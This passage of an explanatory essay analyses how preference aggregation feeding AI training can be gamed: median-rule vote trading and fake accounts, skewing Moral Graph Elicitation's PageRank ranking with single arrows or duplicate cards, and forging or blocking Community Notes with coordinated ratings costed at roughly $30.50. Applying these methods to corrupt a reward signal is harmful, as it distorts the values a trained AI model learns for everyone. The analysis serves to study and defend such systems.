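A neural network trained to act as the voting rule is still subject to the theorem. An and Du (2026) review such systems in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* and conclude that deterministic ones remain manipulable in principle. Designers can measure how often attacks succeed and train the rule to reduce that rate. In auctions, a common method is to search during training for the most profitable false bid and penalise the rule for it. A weak search misses the most profitable lies, so a rule can appear safe in training and then fail against a better attacker. Some systems also update their rules from past bids, which lets bidders lie now to change the rules later. An and Du list protecting these systems as an open problem. A developer who reruns a public consultation for each new model would face a similar problem.

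*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists designing incentives for truthful feedback as one of the economic problems in preference training. It cautions that some proposed alternatives to standard aggregation are still preprints. The pessimistic median is also a proposal, and its value in practice has yet to be shown.

Some participants may be AI agents, which might be better or worse than people at finding a profitable lie. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues would measure this, but their paper reports no results from language models. It contains 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. A language model casts one ballot and can see the other four. The elections divide equally among five rules:

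- plurality, which counts first places
- Borda
- approval voting, in which voters approve as many options as they like
- instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places
- Copeland

A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 approval ballots, and records which ones would give the model a better winner. At least one ballot would do so in exactly half of the elections. The researchers plan to collect 9,600 responses by testing four model configurations with four prompts. The prompts ask for a sincere vote, ask for the best achievable winner, stress the civic importance of honesty, or give the model the role of an expert in voting theory.

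The results so far are calculations of what simple strategies would achieve. A voter who always votes honestly never finds a profitable lie, and one who picks a valid ballot at random finds one in 22% of the elections where one exists. The random voter's rate ranges from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant-runoff voting. But these rates may not reflect how easily a voter could learn to manipulate each rule. The paper cites experiments by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit with more than 100,000 small neural networks. When the networks had limited information, Borda was comparatively easy for them to manipulate and instant-runoff voting was comparatively difficult.

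The random voter also casts a dishonest ballot in 93% of the elections where no lie could help. A dishonest ballot from a language model is therefore weak evidence of strategy unless it improves the result. Honesty may also vary by model, since *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that truthful bidding in a strategyproof auction depended on which model was bidding.

### Vote trading, extra accounts and the final model

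The median's resistance to coalitions disappears when people can trade votes across features. Suppose training can set firmness and warmth independently, each anywhere from −1 to 1. Ana gives firmness a weight of 3 and warmth −1. Ben gives firmness −1 and warmth 3. Carla gives both −1. If all three report honestly, both medians are −1 and training sets both features to −1, which is worth −2 each to Ana and Ben and 2 to Carla. Ana and Ben then agree that each will report a weight of 1 on the feature they dislike. Both medians become 1 and training sets both features to 1, which is worth 2 each to Ana and Ben and −2 to Carla. The rule is strategyproof, and Ana would have lost by lying alone, but she and Ben both gain by lying together.

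A coalition may not need to lie. The 600 church members in the earlier example were sincere, and because they were a majority of participants, they would determine the median on any question where they agreed. Fake accounts can turn a minority into a majority. If 52 of 100 labelers favour a feature and 48 oppose it, five fake accounts opposing it make the median negative. Value consultations deliberately ask about contested questions, where such close splits are more likely.

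Participants may also care about the final model rather than the number or ranking that the rule reports. Suppose the five people who rated strictness instead score two values from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the model on the value with the higher median. Their scores for clear rules are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, so its median is 5. For calm listening, the first four people give 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the fifth person's honest score is 6, so its median is 6 and it wins. But the fifth person prefers clear rules, and can make it win by scoring calm listening at 0, which lowers that median to 4. They would have had no reason to misreport if they had cared only about how close each median came to their own score.

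Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this gap by judging a misreport by its effect on the final model, but only for models built from known features that training can adjust independently. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model can have desirable properties as an aggregate of people's judgments that the model trained on it lacks. A proof that nobody can gain by misreporting to a consultation therefore has to cover every later step that affects the model's behaviour, including how the developer merges similar answers and where it sets the cut-off.

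## How could a ranked graph of values be skewed?

Moral Graph Elicitation, the process that produces a moral graph, began as a proposal in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, and OpenAI gave the project a grant. The process has many steps between what a participant says and the value a model would learn. Someone who wants a particular value to win could try to influence the cards, the comparisons between them or the ranking, and nobody has proved that honesty is a participant's best strategy.

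### From interview to winning value

In the trial that Klingefjord and colleagues ran, OpenAI's GPT-4 model did much of the work. The process went as follows:

1. The participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In these, a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone wants to know which weapons the January 6 rioters used.
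2. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. A chatbot then asked what they pay attention to in similar choices, what good a rule of theirs protects, or whom they admire for living by the value.
3. GPT-4 turned the answers into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest.
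4. The system compared the card with those already in a pool. If GPT-4 judged that an existing card expressed the same value, the participant saw that card and said how well it fitted. Otherwise the new card joined the pool.
5. GPT-4 picked pairs of cards and wrote stories about people who used to live by one value and now live by the other. The participant read three stories and said whether each person had become wiser.
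6. Where participants agreed, the system drew an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. Each arrow applies in one context, a short phrase such as "when advising someone in distress", which a language model wrote.
7. PageRank ranked the cards in each context.

In this graph, one value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other value or balances it with further concerns. Participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, since both are meant to produce a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does so more effectively. Moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment only shifts attention to a different good, so the graph has no arrow for that move.

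The 500 participants came from the online panel Prolific and were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The process produced a graph of 85 cards and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the graph ranks the values of people with relevant expertise highly. In 60 interviews about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This is only one value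 on one question, so it is weak evidence that the graph favours expertise in general. The result fits the earlier point that a value can win with few initial supporters, which would also help a small organised group.

### One arrow from the leading card

PageRank can be pictured as a person wandering from card to card. Most of the time they follow a random arrow out of the card they are on, and otherwise they jump to any card at random. If a card has no outgoing arrow, they always jump. A card's score is the share of time they spend on it:

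score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × [ Σ score(u) × w(u,v)/W(u) + D/N ]

The sum runs over every card *u* with an arrow to *v*. *N* is the number of cards, and *d*, the damping factor, is the chance of following an arrow, usually 0.85. The weight of the arrow from *u* to *v* is w(u,v), W(u) is the total weight of the arrows leaving *u*, and *D* is the combined score of the cards with no outgoing arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues do not give their damping factor or say whether arrows with more votes carry more weight.

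Suppose a context has four cards. Participants have judged C wiser than both A and B, and nobody has compared X with anything.

| Arrows | A and B (each) | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C, B→C | 0.175 | 0.474 | 0.175 |
| A→C, B→C, C→X | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.412 |
| A→C, B→C, C→X, X→C | 0.038 | 0.480 | 0.445 |
| A→C, B→C, X→C | 0.153 | 0.542 | 0.153 |

C leads at first, but adding one arrow from C to X puts X ahead, even though two arrows point to C and only one points to X. C passes 85% of its score along its only outgoing arrow, so X receives most of the score that C got from A and B. An arrow therefore adds more to a card's score when it comes from a higher-scoring card.

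If participants disagree about whether C or X is wiser, and the system draws an arrow each way, C regains a narrow lead. The scores are the same whether the two sides are equal in number or ten people judged C wiser and one judged X wiser. PageRank divides each arrow's weight by the total weight leaving the same card, and C has only one outgoing arrow, so that arrow carries everything C passes on, even if it rests on one vote. If the system had kept only the majority's arrow, as in the last row, X would have scored 0.153, so the lone dissenter's vote almost triples X's score.

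### What the real system would keep

Klingefjord and colleagues draw an arrow only if a majority of participants agree on it, which would remove the lone dissenter's arrow. Their formal definition of the graph is looser, since each arrow represents one user's view that one value is wiser than another. If a developer followed that definition and gave PageRank the raw judgments, the lone dissenter's arrow would affect the ranking again.

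The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the same trial, adds conditions. The system considers an arrow only once it has enough votes. It drops the arrow if a substantial minority says it should point the other way, if the answers vary too much, or if it would form part of a loop. The numerical cut-offs appear only in the institute's code. These rules would stop X from gaining through a pair of opposing arrows, but they would not stop a single arrow from C to X if the people who judged C and X mostly agreed.

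The rules also make it easier to block an arrow than to create one. Suppose the system drops an arrow when at least a quarter of the people who judge it want it reversed, and fifteen people unanimously support one. Five opponents could remove it, but reversing it would take 46, because the original fifteen would have to fall below a quarter of the total. In the earlier example of 100 parents, removing the arrow from calm listening to finding the need would drop the winner's score from 0.47 to 0.26 and put calm listening first with 0.48.

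Opponents need not even claim that the arrow points the wrong way. Participants can answer that the person in the story became wiser, became less wise, or moved to an unrelated concern, or that they are unsure. The system measures how varied these answers are by their entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where *p* is the share of people giving each answer. *H* is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if the four answers are equally common. Five "unsure" answers added to fifteen in favour would raise it from 0 to 0.81. Whether that would remove the arrow depends on the cut-off.

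Loops give a majority another way to cancel arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop in the trial and ignored its arrows. The strict parents in the earlier example might sincerely judge clear rules wiser than finding the need, which would add a third arrow to that graph and close a loop. Ignoring all three arrows would then leave the values tied at 0.33.

Such conflicts were rare in the trial. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the system dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction. But each arrow rested on few judgments. The 500 participants judged three stories each, which makes 1,500 judgments at most, or an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows in the final graph. (The two accounts of the trial do not explain how 71 candidates became 100 arrows.)

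### What research on web search carries over

Website owners have tried to manipulate PageRank since search engines began using it. They build link farms, groups of pages that exist mainly to raise another page's ranking. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman analysed this tactic in *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006), treating the added pages as fake identities.

The formula shows how a farm works. Suppose a page links only to *k* fake pages, each of which links back to it, while outside links bring it a score of *e*. If *b* is the minimum score, (1 − d)/N, and the web is so large that the fake pages barely change it, the page's score is

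(e + b × (1 + dk)) / (1 − d²)

With no outside links and ten fake pages, the page's score is about 34 times the minimum. The page and the fake pages link to each other, so score that would otherwise leave the page returns to it, and each fake page adds its own minimum score.

Changing the ranking formula would not be enough. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful ranking can resist fake identities if it relies only on the pattern of links and treats all nodes alike. An attacker could add a copy of the whole graph and control the copy of the top-ranked node, which would have to receive the same score as the original.

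In *Ranking Systems: The PageRank Axioms* (2005), Alon Altman and Moshe Tennenholtz showed that a simplified PageRank, without damping, is the only ranking that satisfies five conditions. One condition is that if two pages link to the same places and no page links to both, merging them leaves the order of all other pages unchanged. In *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems* (2007), they considered page owners who care only about their own page's position, and found that in general no ranking can meet several basic requirements at once while giving owners no reason to misreport.

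In both results, the voters are also the candidates, because web pages are ranked by the links between them. In a moral graph, people vote and the values are the candidates. This makes a link farm harder to build, since a fake card passes no score to another card until enough people vote for an arrow between them. But it also removes the protection that page ownership provides on the web, where only the owner of page C can add a link from C to X, and the owner of a respected page has reasons to avoid linking to junk. A values card has no owner, so anyone asked to compare card C with card X can vote for an arrow that transfers C's score to X.

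Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed a defense against link farms in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). Experts choose a small set of reputable sites, fewer than 200 in the paper's experiment, and the random jumps lead only to those. Other sites gain score only through chains of links that start from the trusted set, so a farm that no reputable site links to gets nothing. A moral graph could use trusted cards in the same way, but someone would have to decide which values to trust. Klingefjord and colleagues designed their process to find wise values without naming experts in advance, and choosing trusted cards would give much of that decision back to the operator.

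### Coached interviews

An organised group could also act earlier, by preparing its members for the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because people only learn what a value makes them attend to by living by it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* adds that the interview includes checks against planting a value in someone's mind or settling for one that merely sounds good.

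These checks would probably catch a participant who had memorised only a slogan. They seem much weaker against someone with a rehearsed story and a list of things to notice, since the chatbot can't check whether the story is true. Language models can also write in the required form, as GPT-4 did when it drafted the cards in the trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a large "synthetic moral graph" as a project in progress, so the institute presumably expects models to produce usable material for one.

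The interview can also distort an honest participant's view. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for Christians, and said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, although the purpose of the graph is to guide a shared model. When the chatbot asked again, the participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting the value, but the published card is not limited to Christians. The participant did not agree to remove that limit, though removing it may make for a more tolerant chatbot.

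### Near-duplicate cards and the merging model

Slightly different versions of a card can multiply its influence if the system fails to merge them. Suppose cards A and B point to C, while card D points to X, and C scores 0.36 to X's 0.25. If two near-copies of D are added and participants judge X wiser than each of them, X overtakes C by 0.32 to 0.24, because each copy has its own minimum score and passes most of it to X. The people who voted for the new arrows may have sincerely made the same judgment about three versions of one value.

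Merging similar cards defends against manipulation as well as tidying the graph. The system searches for similar cards by comparing only their lists of things to pay attention to, so changing a value's title does not hide the duplication. GPT-4 then checks whether two cards would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things, whether one card's author would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about, and whether the cards are equally detailed. It also checks whether the authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. In the trial, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

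That figure comes from people who were not trying to get past the merging model. Order of arrival also matters, because the first card to express a value becomes the standard version, which the system offers to later participants with similar views. A group that took part early could therefore choose the wording for everyone with similar views who came later. Those later participants could say that the card fitted badly, but the comparisons use only the standard cards.

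### Who chooses the comparisons?

GPT-4 chose which cards to compare and wrote the stories, under instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore judged a case that the model had already argued. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to test this would be to show half of the participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. Until someone does this, the high agreement in the trial could reflect shared wisdom, persuasive writing or both. An operator who wanted to promote a value could change GPT-4's instructions without altering any votes.

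Participants had some influence over which stories they saw, because the system showed each person the three stories closest in theme to their own value. Members of an organised group who gave similar interviews would therefore tend to judge the same pairs, concentrating their votes where they mattered most. Assigning the comparisons at random would weaken this effect.

Choosing stories by theme can also make agreement within one group look like agreement across groups. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the graph as a bridging result that needs no bridging formula, because an arrow appears only where few people disagree about its direction. The institute found cases where a Republican and a Democrat began with different values and judged the same third value wiser than their own. But the rule counts disagreement among everyone who judged a pair, without checking whether they came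 from different camps. If most people who see stories about religious faith belong to one church, their agreement can produce an arrow that other residents would reject.

Narrow contexts make such small groups more powerful. Each context has its own ranking, and the 100 arrows in the trial covered the contexts of three questions. Where a context has only one arrow, the card it points to wins. That result can apply well beyond the original question. Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this with a parent whose child did not want to take Ritalin, a subject the trial did not cover. GPT-4 matched each stage of the conversation to contexts in the graph and used the winning values to write its replies. A few judgments about how to treat someone in distress could therefore guide many conversations about other subjects.

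### The evidence for robustness

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the interview could elicit more than slogans. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, and sorted the participants into three groups. They then compared how the groups answered a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. People with strongly ideological first answers were as satisfied as everyone else.

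This suggests that the interview did not alienate people with strong political or religious views, which is an achievement on a subject like abortion. But the survey is little help in detecting manipulation, because a participant who had successfully inserted a prepared value into the graph would also report that it expressed what they cared about.

A second argument rests on how people reacted to the winning values. The value that won in the religious part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is for ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues write that 89% of people whose value ranked lower endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. But in the main text, they write that the figure came from asking participants whether their value had ended up in a fair position. Someone can accept a result as fair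 and still prefer their own value.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also argues that a marketing campaign would struggle to get a slogan into the graph, and that outsiders could audit how interviews became cards. It released data from the trial and a tool for exploring the graph. This openness is probably the process's best protection, since an auditor could look for arrows with few votes or groups of similar interviews. It would help less against a group whose members gave varied answers and voted like sincere participants.

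Later work has not filled the gap. A follow-up project, which sought funding on Manifund, planned to train a model on a moral graph and listed resistance to manipulation among its aims. Edelman and colleagues present the graph as a "thick" model of value, one that gives values a defined structure. They argue that unstructured text is open to capture by bad actors, and describe the values from the interviews as robust to distortions. But they also call such models "still mostly theoretical", and leave open whether the process can scale to larger and more diverse populations and what formal guarantees value aggregation can offer.

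No one appears to have published an adversarial test of the process, in which some participants try to promote or block a value while others answer sincerely. The 2023 trial could not provide even an unintended test, because its participants came from a paid panel that an organised group would have found hard to join in large numbers.

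## How can a small group forge or block agreement on Community Notes?

Researchers have tested Community Notes against hostile raters, but nobody seems to have done the same for the moral graph. X publishes the Community Notes code and ratings, so outsiders can add false ratings to a copy of the data and rerun the scoring. An attacker might want X to display a note that lacks real support across viewpoints, or to keep a well-supported note off a post. Succeeding at either would also distort a reward signal that an AI developer built from the ratings.

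### How the score works

Contributors rate one another's notes as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0. The first version of the program, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were favourable. A coordinated group could therefore get any note recommended by giving it enough favourable ratings.

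Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the bridging algorithm that replaced it. It uses matrix factorization, a method that explains a large and mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. For rater *u* and note *n*, the model is

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ, the global mean, is how favourable ratings are overall.
- i_u, the rater intercept, is how lenient this rater is.
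- f_u and f_n, the rater factor and note factor, place the rater and the note on one scale of viewpoints.
- i_n, the note intercept, is the support that leniency and shared viewpoint do not explain.

The algorithm infers the factors from the ratings alone, and in practice they mostly follow political orientation. If a rater and a note have factors with the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. X uses the note intercept as the helpfulness score and displays a note when that score exceeds 0.40. The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly partisan notes.

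The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, so as to make the following sum over all ratings as small as possible:

Σ [ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²) ]

The first term is the prediction error. The others are regularisation terms, which penalise large values to keep the model from overfitting to a few ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. The algorithm therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and attributes only the remainder to the note itself.

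Suppose a note has 68 ratings, about the average in X's data, and every rater has a factor of either 0.5 or −0.5. To simplify the arithmetic, the example keeps the raters' factors and intercepts fixed, with the global mean and every rater intercept at 0.17, a typical value.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 Helpful, all from raters at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.69 | No |
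| 34 Helpful from each side | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |
| 34 Helpful from raters at 0.5, 34 Not Helpful from raters at −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.89 | No |

The first two notes have the same number of ratings, all favourable. In the first case, shared viewpoint can account for most of the support, so the model attributes that support to the factor term. More Helpful ratings from raters at 0.5, however many, would raise the intercept only to about 0.29. In the second case, no single viewpoint fits both groups, so the model attributes the support to the note's intercept.

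### The filter on raters

The essay *Community Notes by X* explains that the algorithm scores notes in two rounds. After the first round, it compares each contributor's ratings with the statuses the notes received. It drops all ratings from contributors who matched less than two thirds of the time, then scores the notes again.

According to the Community Notes documentation, a rating normally counts towards this record only if the contributor made it before the note first received a status other than "Needs More Ratings". This stops people from building a good record by copying known results. Late ratings still affect the note's score.

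The filter should catch contributors who reject everything from one side, if there are few of them. But it measures how well someone predicts the outcome, so an attacker can keep a good record by rating most notes as other people do.

### Forging agreement

The algorithm's only information about raters is their ratings, which an attacker can exploit. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied how coordinated accounts could produce synthetic consensus, meaning apparent agreement between opposed viewpoints. In their attack, some accounts first rate existing notes as one camp would, and others rate them as the rival camp would, so the algorithm places the two groups at different points on the viewpoint scale. When all the accounts then rate the target note as Helpful, the algorithm treats this as agreement between people who usually disagree and raises the note intercept.

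Forging agreement is easier on notes that the other side has not yet rated. Three Helpful ratings from accounts at −0.5 would raise the intercept of the one-sided note in the table from 0.28 to 0.42. X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each half of the scale, so the attacker would need a fourth. The contested note in the last row would need 47 such accounts, because 34 raters at −0.5 have already rejected it.

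Selvam and colleagues first tested whether accounts could acquire the positions they wanted. X publishes ratings 48 hours late, so an attacker has to estimate where the algorithm will place recent notes. The researchers trained a model to predict these positions from the notes' text. In a simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes, aiming for positions spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4. Genuine raters range from about −1 to 1, though most are closer to the middle.

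The researchers then measured how many added ratings it would take to raise a note's score above the 0.40 threshold. They used X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of the notes had Helpful status. The test covered notes less than two weeks old, since X locks the status of older ones. A program added the most effective rating, recalculated the note's score, and repeated this until the score passed the threshold.

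| Notes with a starting score | Fewer than ten added ratings suffice (accounts between −0.4 and 0.4) | Fewer than ten added ratings suffice (accounts between −1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so most of the vulnerable notes had scores between the median and the threshold. The attack works mainly on notes that already have a fair amount of support. None of the notes scoring below −0.05, where X labels a note Not Helpful, could reach the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

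The left-hand column of results is more realistic because it uses only positions that the simulated accounts had reached. The attack also doesn't depend on accounts reaching those positions exactly. When the researchers moved each account's position at random by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99% of cases.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the team. They know the production system well, but they also have a stake in how secure it looks. They simulated the attack on the core matrix factorization algorithm alone, without touching live notes. X's full system has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that often rate together, and X added another in response to the research before the paper came out. The percentages therefore measure the weakness of the core algorithm, not how many notes an attacker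 could get X to display today.

Two other simplifications make the attack look harder than it might be, and a third makes it look easier. The program chose each rating separately, and a better search might find a smaller set that works. The simulation also gave the attacker's accounts average leniency, but an attacker could gain influence by making them look like harsh raters, whose approval counts for more. The third simplification is that the simulated notes received no new ratings from anyone else. A real note attracts more ratings once X displays it, and those may push a weak note back below the threshold.

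### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a Not Helpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score. When the raters' own numbers are held fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line through points on a chart. Each point represents one rating, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating, adjusted for leniency, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at zero, the middle of the viewpoint scale, is the note intercept.

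If everyone who rated the note is on the left, the algorithm has no ratings from the middle and has to extend the line to reach it. A low rating from someone even further left tilts the line, lowering it at the far left and raising it in the middle.

Suppose 68 raters at −0.5 all rate a note Helpful, as with the first note in the earlier table but with the sides reversed. The note's score is 0.28. A Not Helpful rating from someone at −1 raises the score to 0.33, while a Helpful rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.29. If the left's viewpoint explained the support, someone further left should have liked the note even more. The Not Helpful rating makes viewpoint a worse explanation, so the algorithm attributes more of the support to the note itself.

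For a Not Helpful rating to help a note more than a Helpful one, the earlier raters must sit close together on one side, and the new rater must be more extreme in the same direction. If the *N* earlier raters have a mean factor of m, and the new rater has a factor of x, the condition is

variance of the earlier factors < m × (x − m) − 0.03 × (1 + 1/N)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.22 and the variance is zero. Such cases are rare, according to the researchers, but they still make attacks harder to audit, because an investigator who looked only for suspicious Helpful ratings would miss some accounts promoting the note.

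### The $30.50 estimate

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of pushing one note over the threshold at about $30.50. Their formula is

cost = model training + (ratings × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings × cost of a rating)

The cost estimate assumes ten ratings from ten accounts. Each account needs a phone number from a trusted carrier. A cheap prepaid plan costs $3 a month, so ten accounts cost $30 for one month. Each rating takes ten seconds, or about 5 cents of labor at California's minimum wage, so ten ratings add 50 cents. Model training is counted as free because the data are public and the computing needs are small.

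The figure leaves out some of the attack's costs. An account must be six months old before it can rate notes, and ten phone plans for six months would cost $180. The accounts also need rating histories, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account, as in the simulation, and 5 cents a rating. On these assumptions, the first note would cost about $230. That is still cheap for a political campaign or a company, and automation could remove most of the labour cost.

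The attacker could then reuse the same accounts on other notes, which would lower the cost per note. But accounts that repeatedly support the same notes leave a pattern in the public data, and X checks for this kind of joint rating. The estimate therefore applies best to a single attack on one important note. A long campaign would need more accounts or more varied behaviour, and the paper doesn't estimate what that would cost.

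### Blocking agreement

A small group can also use the same mathematics to block notes. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could pull many displayed notes back below 0.40, though they give no percentages comparable to those for forging. X makes this slightly harder by letting some displayed notes stay up until they fall below 0.39. But its rules can also help an attacker, because a note that receives many critical tags, such as the tag for unreliable sources, must reach 0.50 to be displayed.

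In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied blocking across the whole system. Nobody knows the true quality of every real note, so real data can't show how often the algorithm wrongly hides a good one. Instead, they simulated notes with known helpfulness and viewpoints, and raters with known leniency and viewpoints. They ran X's published code on the simulated ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

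The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The researchers used X's data to set the mix of favourable and unfavourable ratings and the spread of ratings across notes and raters.

Even with honest raters, the algorithm failed to display many helpful notes. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of them. In the realistic-sized runs the figure was over 40%, and it passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30–40% for its most favourable setting.)

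Sparse ratings are probably part of the reason. Notes averaged 92 ratings in the larger runs and 2,000 in the small test. X's production code applies the same total penalty to every note, which pulls the scores of notes with few ratings more strongly towards zero. But note quality also varied more in the larger runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse ratings.

The researchers then turned some raters into "bad raters", who rated notes honestly unless a note deserved display. In one version, they attacked every deserving note without coordinating. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system displayed only unhelpful notes. When the bad raters misbehaved only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

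In the other version, coordinated bad raters attacked only deserving notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of those notes. The algorithm went from displaying around 20% of the targeted side's notes to around 1%, while the other side's notes were largely unaffected.

The number of attackers needed also depended on the honest raters. Coordinated attackers had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The system was most robust when honest raters were not polarised and rated notes from both sides equally often. It was weaker when they were polarised, or when they mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other.

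These percentages refer to the whole pool of raters, which numbered 1.15 million in the X data the researchers used. So 5% would be about 58,000 accounts and 20% about 231,000, neither of which is a small group. But breaking the whole system is a much larger task than hiding one note. In the simulation, an average note would have received about 5 false ratings when bad raters were 5% of the pool, 11 at 12% and 18 at 20%. An attacker who cared about only a few notes could concentrate a small number of accounts on them, so these results are compatible with the finding that fewer than ten ratings can change a note's status.

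The filter on raters failed because it selects them by whether their ratings match the outcome. While bad raters were rare, the outcome reflected honest opinion and the filter removed most of them. Once there were enough bad raters to change which notes passed, their ratings matched the new outcome and the filter kept them. When the attackers were coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest. Turning the filter off barely changed the error rates.

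The filter is the only production safeguard the paper describes, so the 12% and 20% thresholds may not apply to X's full system. The simulated attackers also had an advantage, because they always knew which notes deserved display. Real partisans would make mistakes and give some of their false ratings to notes that would have failed anyway.

### Coordination, partisanship and effect

Evidence of blocking on X itself is thinner. The news outlet Indicator identified a group of five accounts that worked during the 2024 UK election to remove corrective notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others connected to the Conservative Party. The accounts rated 97% of those notes as unhelpful. They also posted their own notes saying that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

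The identical wording and shared targets are good evidence of coordination, but they don't show whether the party knew about the accounts. Indicator could not establish who ran them, and there may not have been five separate people. Whoever ran them may have believed what they wrote, and Indicator notes that the group's arguments were not always wrong.

The effect is harder to establish. Indicator writes that the effort "appears to have resulted in" an unusually large loss of visible notes but did not always succeed. Five accounts could plausibly tip a close case. In the simplified model used earlier, five Not Helpful ratings from one side would lower the score of an evenly supported note with 68 ratings from 0.43 to just under 0.39. But tweets by a prime minister during an election attract many sincere partisans, who may have rejected the same notes. Rerunning X's published code without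 the five accounts' ratings would show more directly which notes would have stayed up.

Notes often lose their Helpful status without any known campaign against them. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost that status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified users or accounts with many followers.

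To see why, the researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after X first displayed each note. Display increased the number of ratings by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Contributors whose rating histories resembled the note writer's became more favourable after display, while those with opposed histories became less favourable. The opposed group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When they reran the algorithm without that group's later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

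Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear less because of their quality than because of partisan or strategic rating. Opposed raters also became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources, which supports this conclusion. But removing a group's negative ratings tends to raise scores whether or not those ratings were fair. Some of the notes may also have passed 0.40 because their early ratings happened to be favorable, in which case their scores would tend to fall as more people rated them, even without bias.

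The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation, so the 30.2% figure does not measure how often people game the system. It does show that consensus on Community Notes is often fragile, which makes it easier for a coordinated group to change a note's status and harder for an investigator to prove that it did.

### A veto for each side

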